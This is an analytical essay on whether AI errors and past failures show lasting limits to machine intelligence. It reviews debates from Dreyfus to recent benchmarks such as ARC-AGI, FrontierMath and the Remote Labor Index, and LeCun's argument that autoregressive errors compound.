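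Chilson and Schwitzgebel discuss altered photographs that fool image-recognition networks but not people. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that the networks were responding consistently to real features of the images that people can't see. Critics have taken these errors as evidence that a network never learned what the object was. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare the errors to optical illusions, which nobody cites as evidence that people lack general intelligence, even though they look just as silly to anyone immune to them.

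Chilson and Schwitzgebel limit their claim to failures on a single task or a small range of tasks, so a defender couldn't use it to excuse every new failure as "strange". Failures across a wide range of tasks would still count against a system, because they would narrow the goals it can achieve. By the same rule, enthusiasts can't infer broad ability from a high score on an IQ test. And if there is no single scale of intelligence, there is no single answer to whether machines will "match" people, although one can still ask this about each task.

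### The exchange in *Nature*

The debate in *Nature* over whether AI is already generally intelligent involves the same disagreement. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) started from a common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". According to Erika Johnson's article for their university, they think general intelligence does not require perfection or mastery of every subject, since no person has either, and need not work like a human mind or surpass one.

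Chen and colleagues then propose three levels of evidence. The first is ordinary conversation, and Johnson notes that in a 2025 experiment people judged GPT-4.5 to be human 73% of the time, more often than they judged the actual humans to be. The second is expert work, such as performing at gold-medal level in olympiads and solving doctoral-level problems. The third is revolutionary discovery, which few people ever achieve. Chen and colleagues argue that language models had reached the first two levels, and that people credit each other with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

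Daily Nous quotes Chen and colleagues' reply to the problem of hallucination, in which models fluently state falsehoods. They say that people are also prone to "false memories, cognitive biases and perceptual illusions". The philosopher Elisa Freschi objected in the comments that this reply conflates two meanings of "hallucinate". In her view, a model merely picks the wrong statistical match, so it can make mistakes quite unlike human ones. Her objection shows that the comparison with people is incomplete, but Chen and colleagues need the comparison only to show that making errors doesn't rule out intelligence. They rely on their other claim, that intelligence need not resemble ours, to account for errors that people don't make.

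That claim fits awkwardly with their definition, which itself makes human abilities the standard, as Daniel Story pointed out in the same discussion. A machine may do the tasks in its own way, but it must be able to do nearly all of them, so every ordinary mental task it can't do counts against it. Their case depends more on how many such tasks there are, and how many exceptions "almost all" allows, than on whether the mistakes look odd.

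Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, reply that Chen and colleagues confuse "statistical approximation" with general intelligence. They say the term originally meant robust and flexible competence in new situations, which high scores on familiar tests don't establish. They compare current AI systems to pigeons that learned to pick out photographs with people in them. The pigeons succeeded even with new photographs, but nobody credits them with flexible reasoning.

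They also cite an experiment in which people and models rated the reliability of news sources. People and models often reached the same verdict but used different criteria. When the evidence was thin or mixed, people often lowered their confidence or withheld judgement, while models tended to give a confident answer. This overconfidence is a serious weakness in an adviser, but whether it reveals anything about intelligence as such is less clear. The models may still contain some information about whether their answers are right. Lampinen and colleagues found that models gave higher probabilities to their answers when those answers were right.

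Quattrociocchi and colleagues conclude that similar behaviour alone provides no insight into the underlying process. Yet they learned that the processes differed by looking at more behaviour, including the criteria and the confidence. Their examples support harder and more varied tests. So do the pigeons, since a pigeon fails as soon as the task changes. They also played down AI's solutions to open problems in mathematics because some of these problems had received little attention. That isn't true of the Navier–Stokes problem, which OpenAI's models had solved by September. That result doesn't affect other shortcomings on their list, such as the lack of persistent goals.

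Vannacci (2026) makes a different objection in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, arguing that we explain human behaviour by intelligence because we don't fully understand how minds produce it. We do know how language models work, and Vannacci considers "statistical optimization of token prediction" enough to explain their behaviour without intelligence. Vannacci accepts that machines could in principle be generally intelligent, but would want evidence that a machine's known mechanism can't fully account for its behaviour.

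No machine could provide that evidence, because everything a machine does has a mechanism behind it. A complete neuroscience would find mechanisms for everything people do too, and nobody would then stop calling them intelligent. Grzankowski and colleagues argue that two explanations can both be correct at different levels. A model that completes "2 + 2 =" is both predicting the next token and doing a sum. Token prediction is also a poor explanation of errors, because it applies equally to right and wrong answers. Unlike the patterns that Bertolazzi and colleagues found inside their models, it can't be used to predict which answers will be wrong.

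In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, the philosopher Edward Feser (2026) objects to defining intelligence in terms of "cognitive" tasks. He argues that the definition is circular, because "cognitive" usually means requiring intelligence, and that a perfect imitation of intelligence would also satisfy it. For Feser, intelligence is the ability to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason from one proposition to another. He argues that computers can only imitate this because they process symbols by their physical form rather than their meaning, just as stage magicians can only imitate magic however good their tricks become.

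Feser explains machine errors in the same way. A word's form is usually a reliable guide to its meaning, but when it isn't, a program can get "tripped up" and reveal that it understands nothing. He thinks more data would only make the imitation more convincing, so his conclusion would be the same if the errors disappeared. He also says that injury or immaturity can prevent a person's intelligence from showing itself. He therefore treats human failure as compatible with intelligence but machine failure as revealing its absence, and only his claim about symbols and meaning can justify the difference.

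### Evidence from likeness and from difference

People can reason even though the content of an argument sways them, which refutes the general claim that nothing swayed by content can reason. But an error that a machine shares with people is poor evidence that it also shares their ability. Two of the models that Lampinen and colleagues tested, Chinchilla and the medium-sized PaLM 2, had the human bias but little of the human skill. They judged arguments mainly by whether the conclusion was believable, whatever the logic.

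An error that people don't make is evidence that a machine works differently from people, and a reason to test it directly on each task that matters. The error is evidence of a missing ability if it persists in a fair test and appears across many tasks that need that ability. Even then, it would show a difference only between that machine and people. Showing a difference in kind between people and all machines would require errors that machines of very different designs make and people don't. The riddle errors come only from language models, and Gemini 3.1 Pro made far fewer of them than the other models.

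## What became of earlier claims that AI could not do something

Since the first computers, people have confidently claimed that machines will never do certain things, and many of those claims can now be checked. If AI's failures at a given time reliably showed its permanent limits, machines should still be unable to do most of what critics once ruled out.

### Dreyfus and the limits of digital computers

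In 1957 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, predicted that within ten years a computer would become world chess champion, discover and prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics admired. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus spent the summer of 1964 examining such claims at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), he described a pattern of early success and bold predictions followed by unexpected difficulties in one field after another. A chess program that Simon had written with two colleagues played poorly, and in 1960 a ten-year-old novice beat it in 35 moves. Machine translation began well with automatic dictionaries, but after ten years and about $16 million of American government funding, Dreyfus considered it AI's clearest failure.

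Dreyfus thought that early programs succeeded at tasks where a computer could follow exact rules or search the possibilities. He argued that harder tasks need abilities only people have, such as picking out what matters and tolerating ambiguity. For example, whether a chess piece is in danger depends on which pieces defend it, who is ahead and whether either side can force checkmate. Those in turn depend on which pieces are in danger. A human player defines danger only as precisely as the current move requires. A programmer who tries to define it fully in advance ends up with a circular definition, and one who cuts the definition short gets a program that plays crudely.

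Dreyfus sorted tasks into four kinds and said what digital computers could do with each:

| Kind of task | Examples | Prospects for digital computers |
|---|---|---|
| Simple association | Word-by-word translation | Good |
| Simple formal | Noughts and crosses, draughts | Good |
| Complex formal | Chess, go, harder mathematical proofs | Small |
| Non-formal | Natural language, riddles, distorted patterns | None |

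He concluded that "the boundary is near", but he did not claim that it applied to all machines. He thought significant progress on the last two kinds of task would need "computers of an entirely different sort", for which the human brain was the only existing model.

Digital computers have since gone far past that boundary. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and language models now translate well and write fluently.

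In *What ChatGPT Still Can't Do (But We Might Do With It)*, Martin and Williams (2025) identify a gap in Dreyfus's argument about chess. Dreyfus considered three ways for a computer to play well. It could follow every line of play, which is hopeless because there are at least 10¹²⁰ possible games. It could use a mathematical shortcut, but nobody knew one. Or it could follow rules of thumb supplied by experts, but he thought experts can't put what they know into rules.

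Deep Blue searched ahead on a huge scale, but it also used a method Dreyfus had not considered. It stored 700,000 grandmaster games and favoured moves that strong players had won with in the same position. The program could therefore benefit from experts' skill even if no expert could explain it. Denning's argument from tacit knowledge has a similar gap, since a machine can learn from what people do as well as from what they can put into words.

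In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), the computer scientist Seymour Papert objected that whenever one algorithm failed, Dreyfus concluded that no algorithm could solve the problem. Papert also complained that Dreyfus drew conclusions about all digital computers from the "puny machines" of the first decade, without asking what a machine with a million times their capacity might do.

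The different sort of computer that Dreyfus had in mind raises a further problem. He quoted the mathematician Claude Shannon, who imagined a machine that worked with patterns and vague similarities, and in which no single component had an easily described job. That describes a neural network fairly well, but neural networks run on ordinary digital computers. Dreyfus would have needed to show that a digital computer couldn't imitate such a machine.

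Although Dreyfus's conclusion about digital computers has not held up, he was right about a good deal. Simon's ten-year deadline for a computer chess champion passed in 1967, three decades before there was one. *AI prediction case study 2*, an assessment on the website LessWrong, credits Dreyfus with recognising the cycle of hype and disappointment and the difficulty that ambiguous language would cause. It faults him mainly for pushing his predictions to extremes. His criticism of hand-written rules has also held up well. He observed that people learn non-formal skills from examples and without rules, which is roughly how machines eventually learned them.

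### The image bet

A bet from 2022 is a cleaner test, because both sides agreed on the terms in advance. OpenAI's DALL-E 2 had just shown that AI could draw attractive pictures from a written description, or prompt, but it often combined the parts wrongly. If asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it might put the lipstick on the astronaut. Researchers call the missing skill compositionality, which here means combining the parts of a picture as the prompt specifies.

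Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, expected slightly better models to fix most of these errors within months. A reader called Vitor replied that the failure was "the very heart of the issue" and that truly solving it seemed "AI-complete", or as hard as building human-level AI. They bet $100 on five prompts, which Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* gives in full. They asked for:

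1. a woman in a library, in stained glass, with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth
2. an oil painting of a man in a factory who is looking at a cat in a top hat
3. digital art of a child crossing a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail
4. a 3D picture of an astronaut in space holding a fox that has lipstick on
5. a farmer in a cathedral with a red basketball, in pixel art.

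The best model available on 1 June 2025 would draw ten pictures for each prompt. A prompt counted as solved if at least one of the ten was correct in every detail, and Alexander needed three of the five. The scores rose as follows:

| Date | Model | Score | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0/5 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Google Imagen | 1/5 | Surge AI |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2/5 | Surge AI |
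| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3/5 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5/5 | Gwern, the agreed judge |

The verdict depends partly on who judges the results. In Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, Alexander gave the September 2022 pictures 3/5 and declared victory. Readers objected, so the data-labelling company Surge AI asked ten people to rate them. Only the cat clearly passed. The raters split evenly on the llama, whose bell looked like a globe, and none of them saw a farmer in the basketball picture. Imagen refused to draw people, so the prompts asked for robots instead. Surge AI also had people guess the prompts from the pictures alone, and nobody mentioned lipstick on the fox or a bell on the llama's tail, which are easier to see when one expects them.

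The December 2024 score of 3/5 would have been enough to win, but Alexander graded it himself, and his grading had been too generous before. GPT-4o's result is much more reliable because the model got all five right on the first try and the agreed judge accepted them.

In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus conceded that Alexander had won the bet but denied that five prompts could show mastery of compositionality. The prompts had been public for three years, so they could have entered the training data, along with pictures made to match them. He gave GPT-4o a new prompt with five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a bear with three heads and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels. GPT-4o failed four times in a row. In one attempt, the person had two arms, the bear had two heads and the bicycle had a wheel.

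Alexander had found a similar failure. He asked GPT-4o for a picture of a fox wearing lipstick, with a red basketball under its arm, a newspaper with a particular headline, and a raven on its shoulder holding a key. The model couldn't get it quite right. Alexander compared it to someone trying to remember a long instruction after hearing it once. He admitted he couldn't prove this, but he expected the problem to disappear when models could plan a picture, draw part of it and check it against the prompt.

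Marcus is right that five prompts are too few to establish a general ability. But memorisation doesn't fully explain the improvement, because he also reports that GPT-4o got a prompt right that was not part of the bet, which asked for a nightclub scene in which a scientist holds a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top of it. GPT-4o had apparently become better at combining parts in general, but still failed when a prompt contained too many. This is a substantial weakness, but a different one from being unable to combine parts at all. The bet allowed any kind of model, so the result can't show whether a bigger version of the 2022 design would have been enough.

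Marcus predicted that such failures would still be easy to find in late 2027, and blamed "limitations inherent in LLMs". That date is still a year away. In April, Willison (2026) shared a picture in which ChatGPT Images 2.0 had drawn a horse riding an astronaut, who was riding a pelican on a bicycle. Marcus had written an essay about the horse riding an astronaut in 2022. One picture that somebody chose to post can't settle the question, though, and a proper test would need many new prompts.

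### ARC, FrontierMath and the Remote Labor Index

Marcus also mentioned that models did poorly on ARC-AGI-2. In this set of puzzles, a system sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. The AI researcher François Chollet designed the ARC tests to measure reasoning on unfamiliar problems, and the ARC Prize organisers keep the final puzzles hidden. The winning entry in 2025 scored 24.03%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won in December 2026 with 91.25%, and that three other teams passed 85%.

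These systems ran offline, so they couldn't consult a larger model. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a system that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. It ran an openly available language model on four graphics processors for twelve hours. Several agents separately wrote and tested small programs to transform the grids, and a further step inspected and revised their answers. Frieder attributes the result to many complementary improvements rather than a single idea.

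ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, uses games with no stated rules or goal, so players have to experiment to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. People can solve all of the games, but leading models scored badly at first. OpenAI found that part of the problem was the test setup, which let models keep notes between moves but not their earlier reasoning. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels when it could keep its reasoning and compress that reasoning as it grew.

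Later models show the same difference between the standard setup and an adapter that preserves their reasoning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the September figures, and Faisal gives those for December:

| Model | Standard setup | With adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (December 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (December 2026) | 49.8% | 97.5% |

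Claude Fable 5.2 has the best score on the standard setup, 81.2%. The adapter seems fair if the test is meant to measure how well a system explores and plans, since human players also remember what they were thinking a moment ago. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels, so it didn't succeed simply by trying everything.

The writer Benjamin Todd, who was more optimistic than most forecasters, predicted that the best score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems, would be 32% by the end of 2026. Models reached 94% by September, as Todd (2026) reports in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

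Ordinary paid work has been harder for AI systems. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent succeeded 2.5% of the time. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for GPT-6 Astra.

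Even the best model still fails on nearly six projects in ten, and GPT-6 Astra, which solved almost all of the ARC games with the adapter, fails on about four in five. These failures matter to anyone who relies on the systems. But the lowest failure rate fell from 97.5% to 58.7% in 13 months, so the failures of October 2025 were poor evidence of a permanent limit.

### From First Proof to the Riemann hypothesis

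In February 2026, eleven mathematicians set AI a test called First Proof, made up of ten lemmas, which are minor theorems that help to prove larger ones. They withheld their own proofs for nine days. Howlett (2026), in *First Proof is AI's toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, reports that in the mathematicians' own trials, models produced confident proofs of all ten lemmas, but only two were correct. One of the two was less impressive because a nearly identical proof already existed. A sketch of the proof of another lemma was in a web archive, but the models still couldn't fill in the gaps.

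OpenAI's unreleased models, which had feedback from human experts, did better. The company thought six of the models' ten proofs were probably correct, though mathematicians soon pointed out possible gaps in at least one. Howlett concluded that AI was "not about to replace mathematicians". Daniel Litt, a mathematician who had no part in the test, had expected two or three clearly correct solutions from publicly available models. Even a few correct solutions would probably have been impossible some months earlier.

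Nine months later, AI helped to prove the most famous conjecture in mathematics. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859, and it concerns the distribution of prime numbers. If π(x) is the number of primes up to x, and Li(x) is a standard estimate of that number, the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that for some constant C and all x ≥ 2,

|π(x) − Li(x)| ≤ C √x log x.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that Alpöge had found with Claude. It was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day, Lean's community certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

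A model can pass an exam by repeating an answer from its training data, but here nobody had a proof for it to repeat. It could have learned definitions, techniques and earlier theorems from that data, as mathematicians learn them from books, but it still had to find a complete chain of steps to the conclusion. A supposedly new problem may already have a solution somewhere, as the ninth First Proof problem did, but mathematicians would almost certainly have noticed a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

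The computer check also rules out the possibility that the proof is persuasive nonsense, like most of the First Proof answers, which experts needed days to examine. Lean accepts a proof only if each step follows from what came before, so persuasive writing doesn't help. People still have to confirm that the statement in Lean is the Riemann hypothesis, but that is far easier than reading the proof.

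Claude's share of the credit is less clear. Alpöge guided the approach, but he said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The proof refutes the claim that AI can contribute nothing new to mathematics, but it doesn't show that Claude could have done it alone.

### Sceptical predictions that have held

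Some sceptical predictions have held up. The best known is that language models would keep stating falsehoods fluently, and they still do, though less often. Models gave First Proof's organisers eight wrong proofs with complete confidence, and in the autumn GPT-6 Astra called two solvable physics problems impossible. The proof checker Lean can catch a false proof, but no comparable tool exists for most questions about medicine, history or the news.

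Sceptics have often been right that progress would take longer than forecast. Dreyfus correctly doubted Simon's ten-year forecast for chess. In 2022, Vitor reminded Alexander of a forecast that language models with 100 trillion weights would exist by about then, which had not come true. Robots still could not do general housework in February 2026, though some people had expected it for decades.

Dreyfus also expected computers to be most useful in the near future as partners for people. He suggested that a chess player would be formidable if they could pick out the interesting part of a position and have a machine calculate the rest. Alpöge and Claude worked in a somewhat similar way, but Claude did much more than calculate.

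These successful predictions were about a date, a particular method or a weakness that would take time to overcome. None required claiming that machines would never do something. Marcus's prediction about pictures also has a date, so it can be checked.

### Moving the goalposts

Optimists often complain that critics call a task essential to intelligence until a machine does it, then call it unimportant. The philosopher Daniel Dennett made this charge on television the day after Deep Blue's victory, saying that Dreyfus had once been sure no machine could ever play chess. Dreyfus replied that he had always said computers could, in principle, play chess at world-champion level.

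Martin and Williams checked the record and found some truth on both sides. In 1965 Dreyfus wrote that a computer can in principle solve any problem whose data and rules are explicit, which includes chess. But he also listed chess among the "uncomputable" games. He never claimed that no computer would beat a ten-year-old at chess, although journalists later reported that he had. The story came from his remark about the 1960 game, and people enjoyed it more because a program called MacHack beat Dreyfus in 1967.

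Other people changed their view of chess more openly. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, McDermott (1997) admitted that only a year earlier he had told students computers would need many more years to challenge the best players. He also noticed many people hurrying to explain that Deep Blue wasn't really intelligent. Dennett later asked, in MIT Technology Review's *Higher Games*, whether the match showed that machines could think or that chess was "not such a deep game after all".

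The second answer is reasonable. Deep Blue could do almost nothing except play chess, so its victory showed that a machine can play superbly without general intelligence. People who had thought chess required general intelligence were right to change their minds. But if winning at chess is not evidence of intelligence, the earlier losses were never good evidence that machines lacked it. Critics who dismiss a test after machines pass it should also give up any conclusions they drew when machines failed it.

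It also matters when the standard for success changes. ARC Prize says openly that it will replace its tests as AI improves, because they are designed to measure whatever gap remains between AI and people. A fourth version, planned for early 2027, is meant to test whether AI can invent new ideas. Replacing the tests is fair, provided that the organisers also report that machines passed the earlier versions.

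Optimists also change the criteria for success after the fact. For example, Alexander's early claim of victory depended on accepting a globe as a bell and a robot in a hat as a farmer.

### Will every barrier fall?

Some optimists argue that AI will overcome every supposed barrier because it has overcome every one so far. Alexander comes close to this view in Astral Codex Ten when he writes that each time people have said AI could never do something without "real understanding", AI has done it through better pattern-matching.

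One weakness of this argument is that nobody can ever confirm a claim that AI will never do something. Suppose that critics make 20 such claims, of which 15 are false and five are true. As machines improve, they refute the false claims one by one, while the true ones remain open. Every settled claim will then have been settled in favour of AI. The same would happen if 19 were true and one was false, so a perfect record of refuted claims doesn't show how many of the open claims are false.

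Forecasts with dates avoid this problem because they can overestimate progress as well as underestimate it. Todd scored 18 months of such forecasts and found that almost everyone had expected too little progress. Superforecasters, who have excellent records of prediction, were among the furthest off. This is better evidence for the optimists than a list of tasks that AI was wrongly said to be incapable of. But Simon's forecasts also had dates, and in 1967 they were better evidence for the sceptics.

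The claims that AI has disproved are not typical of all claims about what it cannot do. Researchers prefer tests that are cheap to run and easy to score, and developers can train models directly on tasks where a computer can check the answer. Mathematics, code and grid puzzles meet both conditions. According to Faisal, the ARC Prize team said that in 2026 AI had shown it could work exhaustively through open problems once someone had formalised them. Cleaning a stranger's kitchen or satisfying a freelance client is much harder to formalise.

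A further objection, older than any of these tests, is that early progress does not mean the goal is within reach. Assuming that it does is known as the first-step fallacy. In 1960 the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel reviewed research on machine translation, where quick early progress had convinced many people that a working system was close. He pointed out that researchers had solved many problems, but "just the simplest ones". Dreyfus compared AI researchers to someone climbing a tree to reach the moon, who gets a little closer with every branch but will never arrive that way.

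The comparison is a good reply to anyone who simply extends a rising line on a graph, because a method can improve steadily and still have a ceiling. In 1965, Dreyfus also had evidence of a ceiling, since progress in chess and translation seemed to have stopped. In 2026, scores on ARC, FrontierMath and the Remote Labor Index were all either still rising or close to the maximum. A ceiling may still exist, but these scores don't show the kind of halt in progress that Dreyfus relied on.

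Bar-Hillel's complaint also no longer fits mathematics, where AI has helped to solve some of the hardest problems. It fits better if one treats mathematics as a first step towards something else, such as running a business or a household. The gap between GPT-6 Astra's scores on games and on freelance projects suggests that success in mathematics may be weak evidence of success in such work.

Dreyfus also compared AI researchers to the alchemists, who had some early success with quicksilver and then spent centuries trying to turn lead into gold. He noted that people did eventually get gold from lead, by changing the nuclei of its atoms. A critic would have been right to say that alchemy would never do it, but wrong to say that nobody ever would.

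## Limits of language models and limits of machines

The best-known critics of language models think these models alone will never reach human-level intelligence. They expect other machines to reach it, and some of these critics are building those machines. They accept the third step of the argument from failure, that a whole design lacks some ability, but reject the fourth, that every machine must lack it.

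### What the critics think is missing

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025, thinks that language models lack a good world model. A world model is an internal picture of how things work that lets a person or animal predict the effects of an action. *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun* quotes him as saying that language models are useful but "missing essential components" for human-level intelligence. In the same interview, he estimates that a person would need 170,000 years to read a model's training text, but he doesn't consider this a large amount of data.

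LeCun's alternative is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA. A language model predicts the next token, whereas a JEPA system compresses what it observes into an abstract description that leaves out unimportant detail, then predicts how that description will change. The AI news site Transformer reports in *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* that a robot running one such system followed commands to move objects it had never seen before. LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion to develop the approach.

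The evidence on whether language models can form world models is mixed. In 2022 researchers trained a small network of the same type as language models on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it the board or the rules. The network developed an internal representation of the board and used it to choose moves, so training on sequences can produce a model of a simple world. Other researchers trained networks that gave almost perfect driving directions in New York City, but the map inside those networks was full of impossible streets, so good predictions are weak evidence of a good world model.

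Gary Marcus wants to combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. The rule x + 0 = x holds for every number, whereas a network that learned addition from examples may fail on unfamiliar ones. Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind scientist, founded Unreasonable Labs to build such a hybrid. Cao compares a language model to a net that has small holes however tightly it is woven, and argues that its fixed weights keep it from having truly new ideas. The company showcases a strong, light and flexible sheet patterned on a butterfly's wing. But when two journalists at Transformer gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same task, it produced something similar that looked passable to them.

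François Chollet, who designed the ARC puzzles, defines intelligence as efficiency at learning new skills, and thinks language models mostly reuse patterns they have learned. He recommends using neural networks to guide a search for small programs that solve each new problem. At least one of the strongest ARC systems of 2026 used a language model to write and test such programs, so Chollet could reasonably count it as support for his approach.

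David Silver, who led DeepMind's research on reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards), thinks the problem lies in the data. His program AlphaZero beat the leading chess program without training on any human games, and his company, Ineffable Intelligence, aims to reach superintelligence without imitating people.

These critics disagree about what is missing, so a language model's mistake rarely supports one of them over the others. If a language model recommends walking to the car wash to get a car washed, LeCun can blame a poor world model, Marcus a missing rule, and Chollet a reliance on familiar patterns. To support one explanation, a critic would have to add the missing part to a system and show that the mistakes disappear.

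### Can a language model keep learning?

Steven Byrnes, an AI researcher, argues that letting a language model's weights keep changing after release wouldn't be enough to make it a continual learner, one that goes on acquiring new knowledge and skills. As readers of Astral Codex Ten summarise his view, a system that learned by imitating human text can't become a continual learner through extra training or by keeping notes, and would have to train as one from the start.

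One reader replied that developers freeze the weights for practical reasons. If a model learned on the job, each company would need its own copy, and that copy would have to start again whenever the developer released a better model. These reasons may explain why the weights stay fixed, but they don't show that a model would learn well enough if it kept learning. Another reader imagined an assistant that learned 100 times more slowly than a person. A colleague who needs five or ten demonstrations of a task is easy to train, but the assistant would need 500 or 1,000, and nobody would give it that many.

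Slow learning is a real weakness of current AI, not only of language models. A teenager in Florida can qualify for a driving licence after 50 hours of supervised practice, whereas Waymo's self-driving cars have covered over 200 million miles. Byrnes believes that no change to a language model's later training could make it a true continual learner, but he gives no argument for this in the passage that readers quote. He expects that some other machine could learn continually, because he thinks today's narrow superhuman systems already do so in their own fields.

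### Do errors inevitably build up?

LeCun also has a mathematical argument. Language models are autoregressive, which means that they generate each token from the tokens before it. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reports that he was still calling such models "doomed" in September 2025. A Japanese page of notes, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, reproduces his own summary. Let e be the probability that a token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. Then an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

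(1 − e)ⁿ.

If e, the chance of an error at each step, is 1% and the answer takes 1,000 steps, the probability of making no errors is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. LeCun accepts that training can reduce e, but argues that only a design that isn't autoregressive can solve the problem.

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but points out that the argument assumes a constant error rate, independent errors, and no way to repair them. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, notes that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption. The assumption about repair matters even more. If a system still makes an error on 1% of steps but repairs 99% of those errors, only one step in 10,000 leaves a lasting error. The probability of completing 1,000 steps without a lasting error is then 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰,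 or about 0.90.

Miranda also describes a system that can go off track and later return. If it goes off track with probability e at each step and returns with probability r, its long-run probability of being on track is r/(r + e). With e = 0.01 and r = 0.1, this probability is about 0.91 after both 1,000 steps and a million. Miranda proposes testing which formula better describes real systems, but has not yet reported results.

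Whether a language model can recover from an error depends on what counts as success. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) assumes that later tokens never undo an earlier error, which is reasonable if every token has to match a reference text. But if only the final answer matters, a model can write a wrong line, correct it and still reach the right answer. In a LessWrong discussion, *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, one commenter thought this was enough to refute LeCun.

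Another commenter also defended LeCun's conclusion, but on different grounds, and argued that the longer a model writes, the less its text resembles anything in its training data, so it has no examples of how to continue. In this commenter's test, GPT-4 played decent chess for about 30 moves, then lost track of the board and suggested three moves, all illegal. Others replied that a text can differ from everything in the training data and still make sense, and the commenter became less convinced that language models were doomed.

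*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested how errors build up. The researchers gave models a list that paired common words with numbers. On each turn, a model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Most models were almost perfect on the first turn, but without a chain of thought, even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. When the researchers inserted wrong totals into the record of earlier turns, the models made more mistakes afterwards, which is worse than LeCun's formula assumes. Larger models had the same problem.

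In reasoning models, earlier mistakes had no effect on later accuracy. These models could also do far more steps in a single answer. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps without a chain of thought, while its reasoning version, R1, managed over 100. Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432 and GPT-5 more than 2,100. By LeCun's formula, a system with a 1% error rate per step has only an even chance of completing 69 steps. Sinha and colleagues point out that the formula also implies large gains from greater accuracy, since reducing the error rate from 1% to 0.1% raises that number to 693.

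Tokens also differ in how much they matter. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond Exponential Decay* that only about 5–10% of tokens depend on distant parts of the text, and that the rest become easier to predict as the text grows. If 100 of 1,000 tokens each have a 1% risk of error and the others almost none, the probability of a correct answer is about 0.37, compared with 0.00004 if all 1,000 have that risk. Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026) concede in *The Architecture of Errors* that no finite set of fixes can cover every kind of failure in an unlimited range of tasks. But they argue that the same few kinds of failure recur within one job, such as reviewing contracts. One piece of evidence is that two error types make up 86% of failures on a programming benchmark. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because one of the two, AssertionError, can cover almost any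 program that runs but gives a wrong result.

LeCun's formula applies to any process with unrepaired errors, including human work. A person who left a mistake in one step out of every 100 couldn't build a bridge or write a reliable textbook. People manage such projects by checking their work, and engineers use error correction to get reliable results from computers and communication lines that sometimes flip bits. Meyerson and colleagues applied error correction to their million-move puzzle. Their method works only if the steps are small enough that the right answer is the most likely one.

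Results from agents provide another check on the formula. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from an organisation that evaluates AI, measures a task by how long it takes a human expert, and finds the length at which an agent succeeds half the time or 80% of the time. If agents made fatal errors at a constant rate, the 80% length would be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about 32%, of the 50% length. The measured values come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*:

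| Model | 50% success | 80% success, if the error rate were constant | 80% success, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 95 minutes | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 114 minutes | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 232 minutes | 70 minutes |

These agents fail on short tasks more often than a constant error rate would predict from their success on long ones. This suggests many failures happen because particular tasks are hard for the agent, whatever their length. The evidence is limited because the margins of error are wide and METR fits a curve of a fixed shape to its results. The figures also leave out the newest models.

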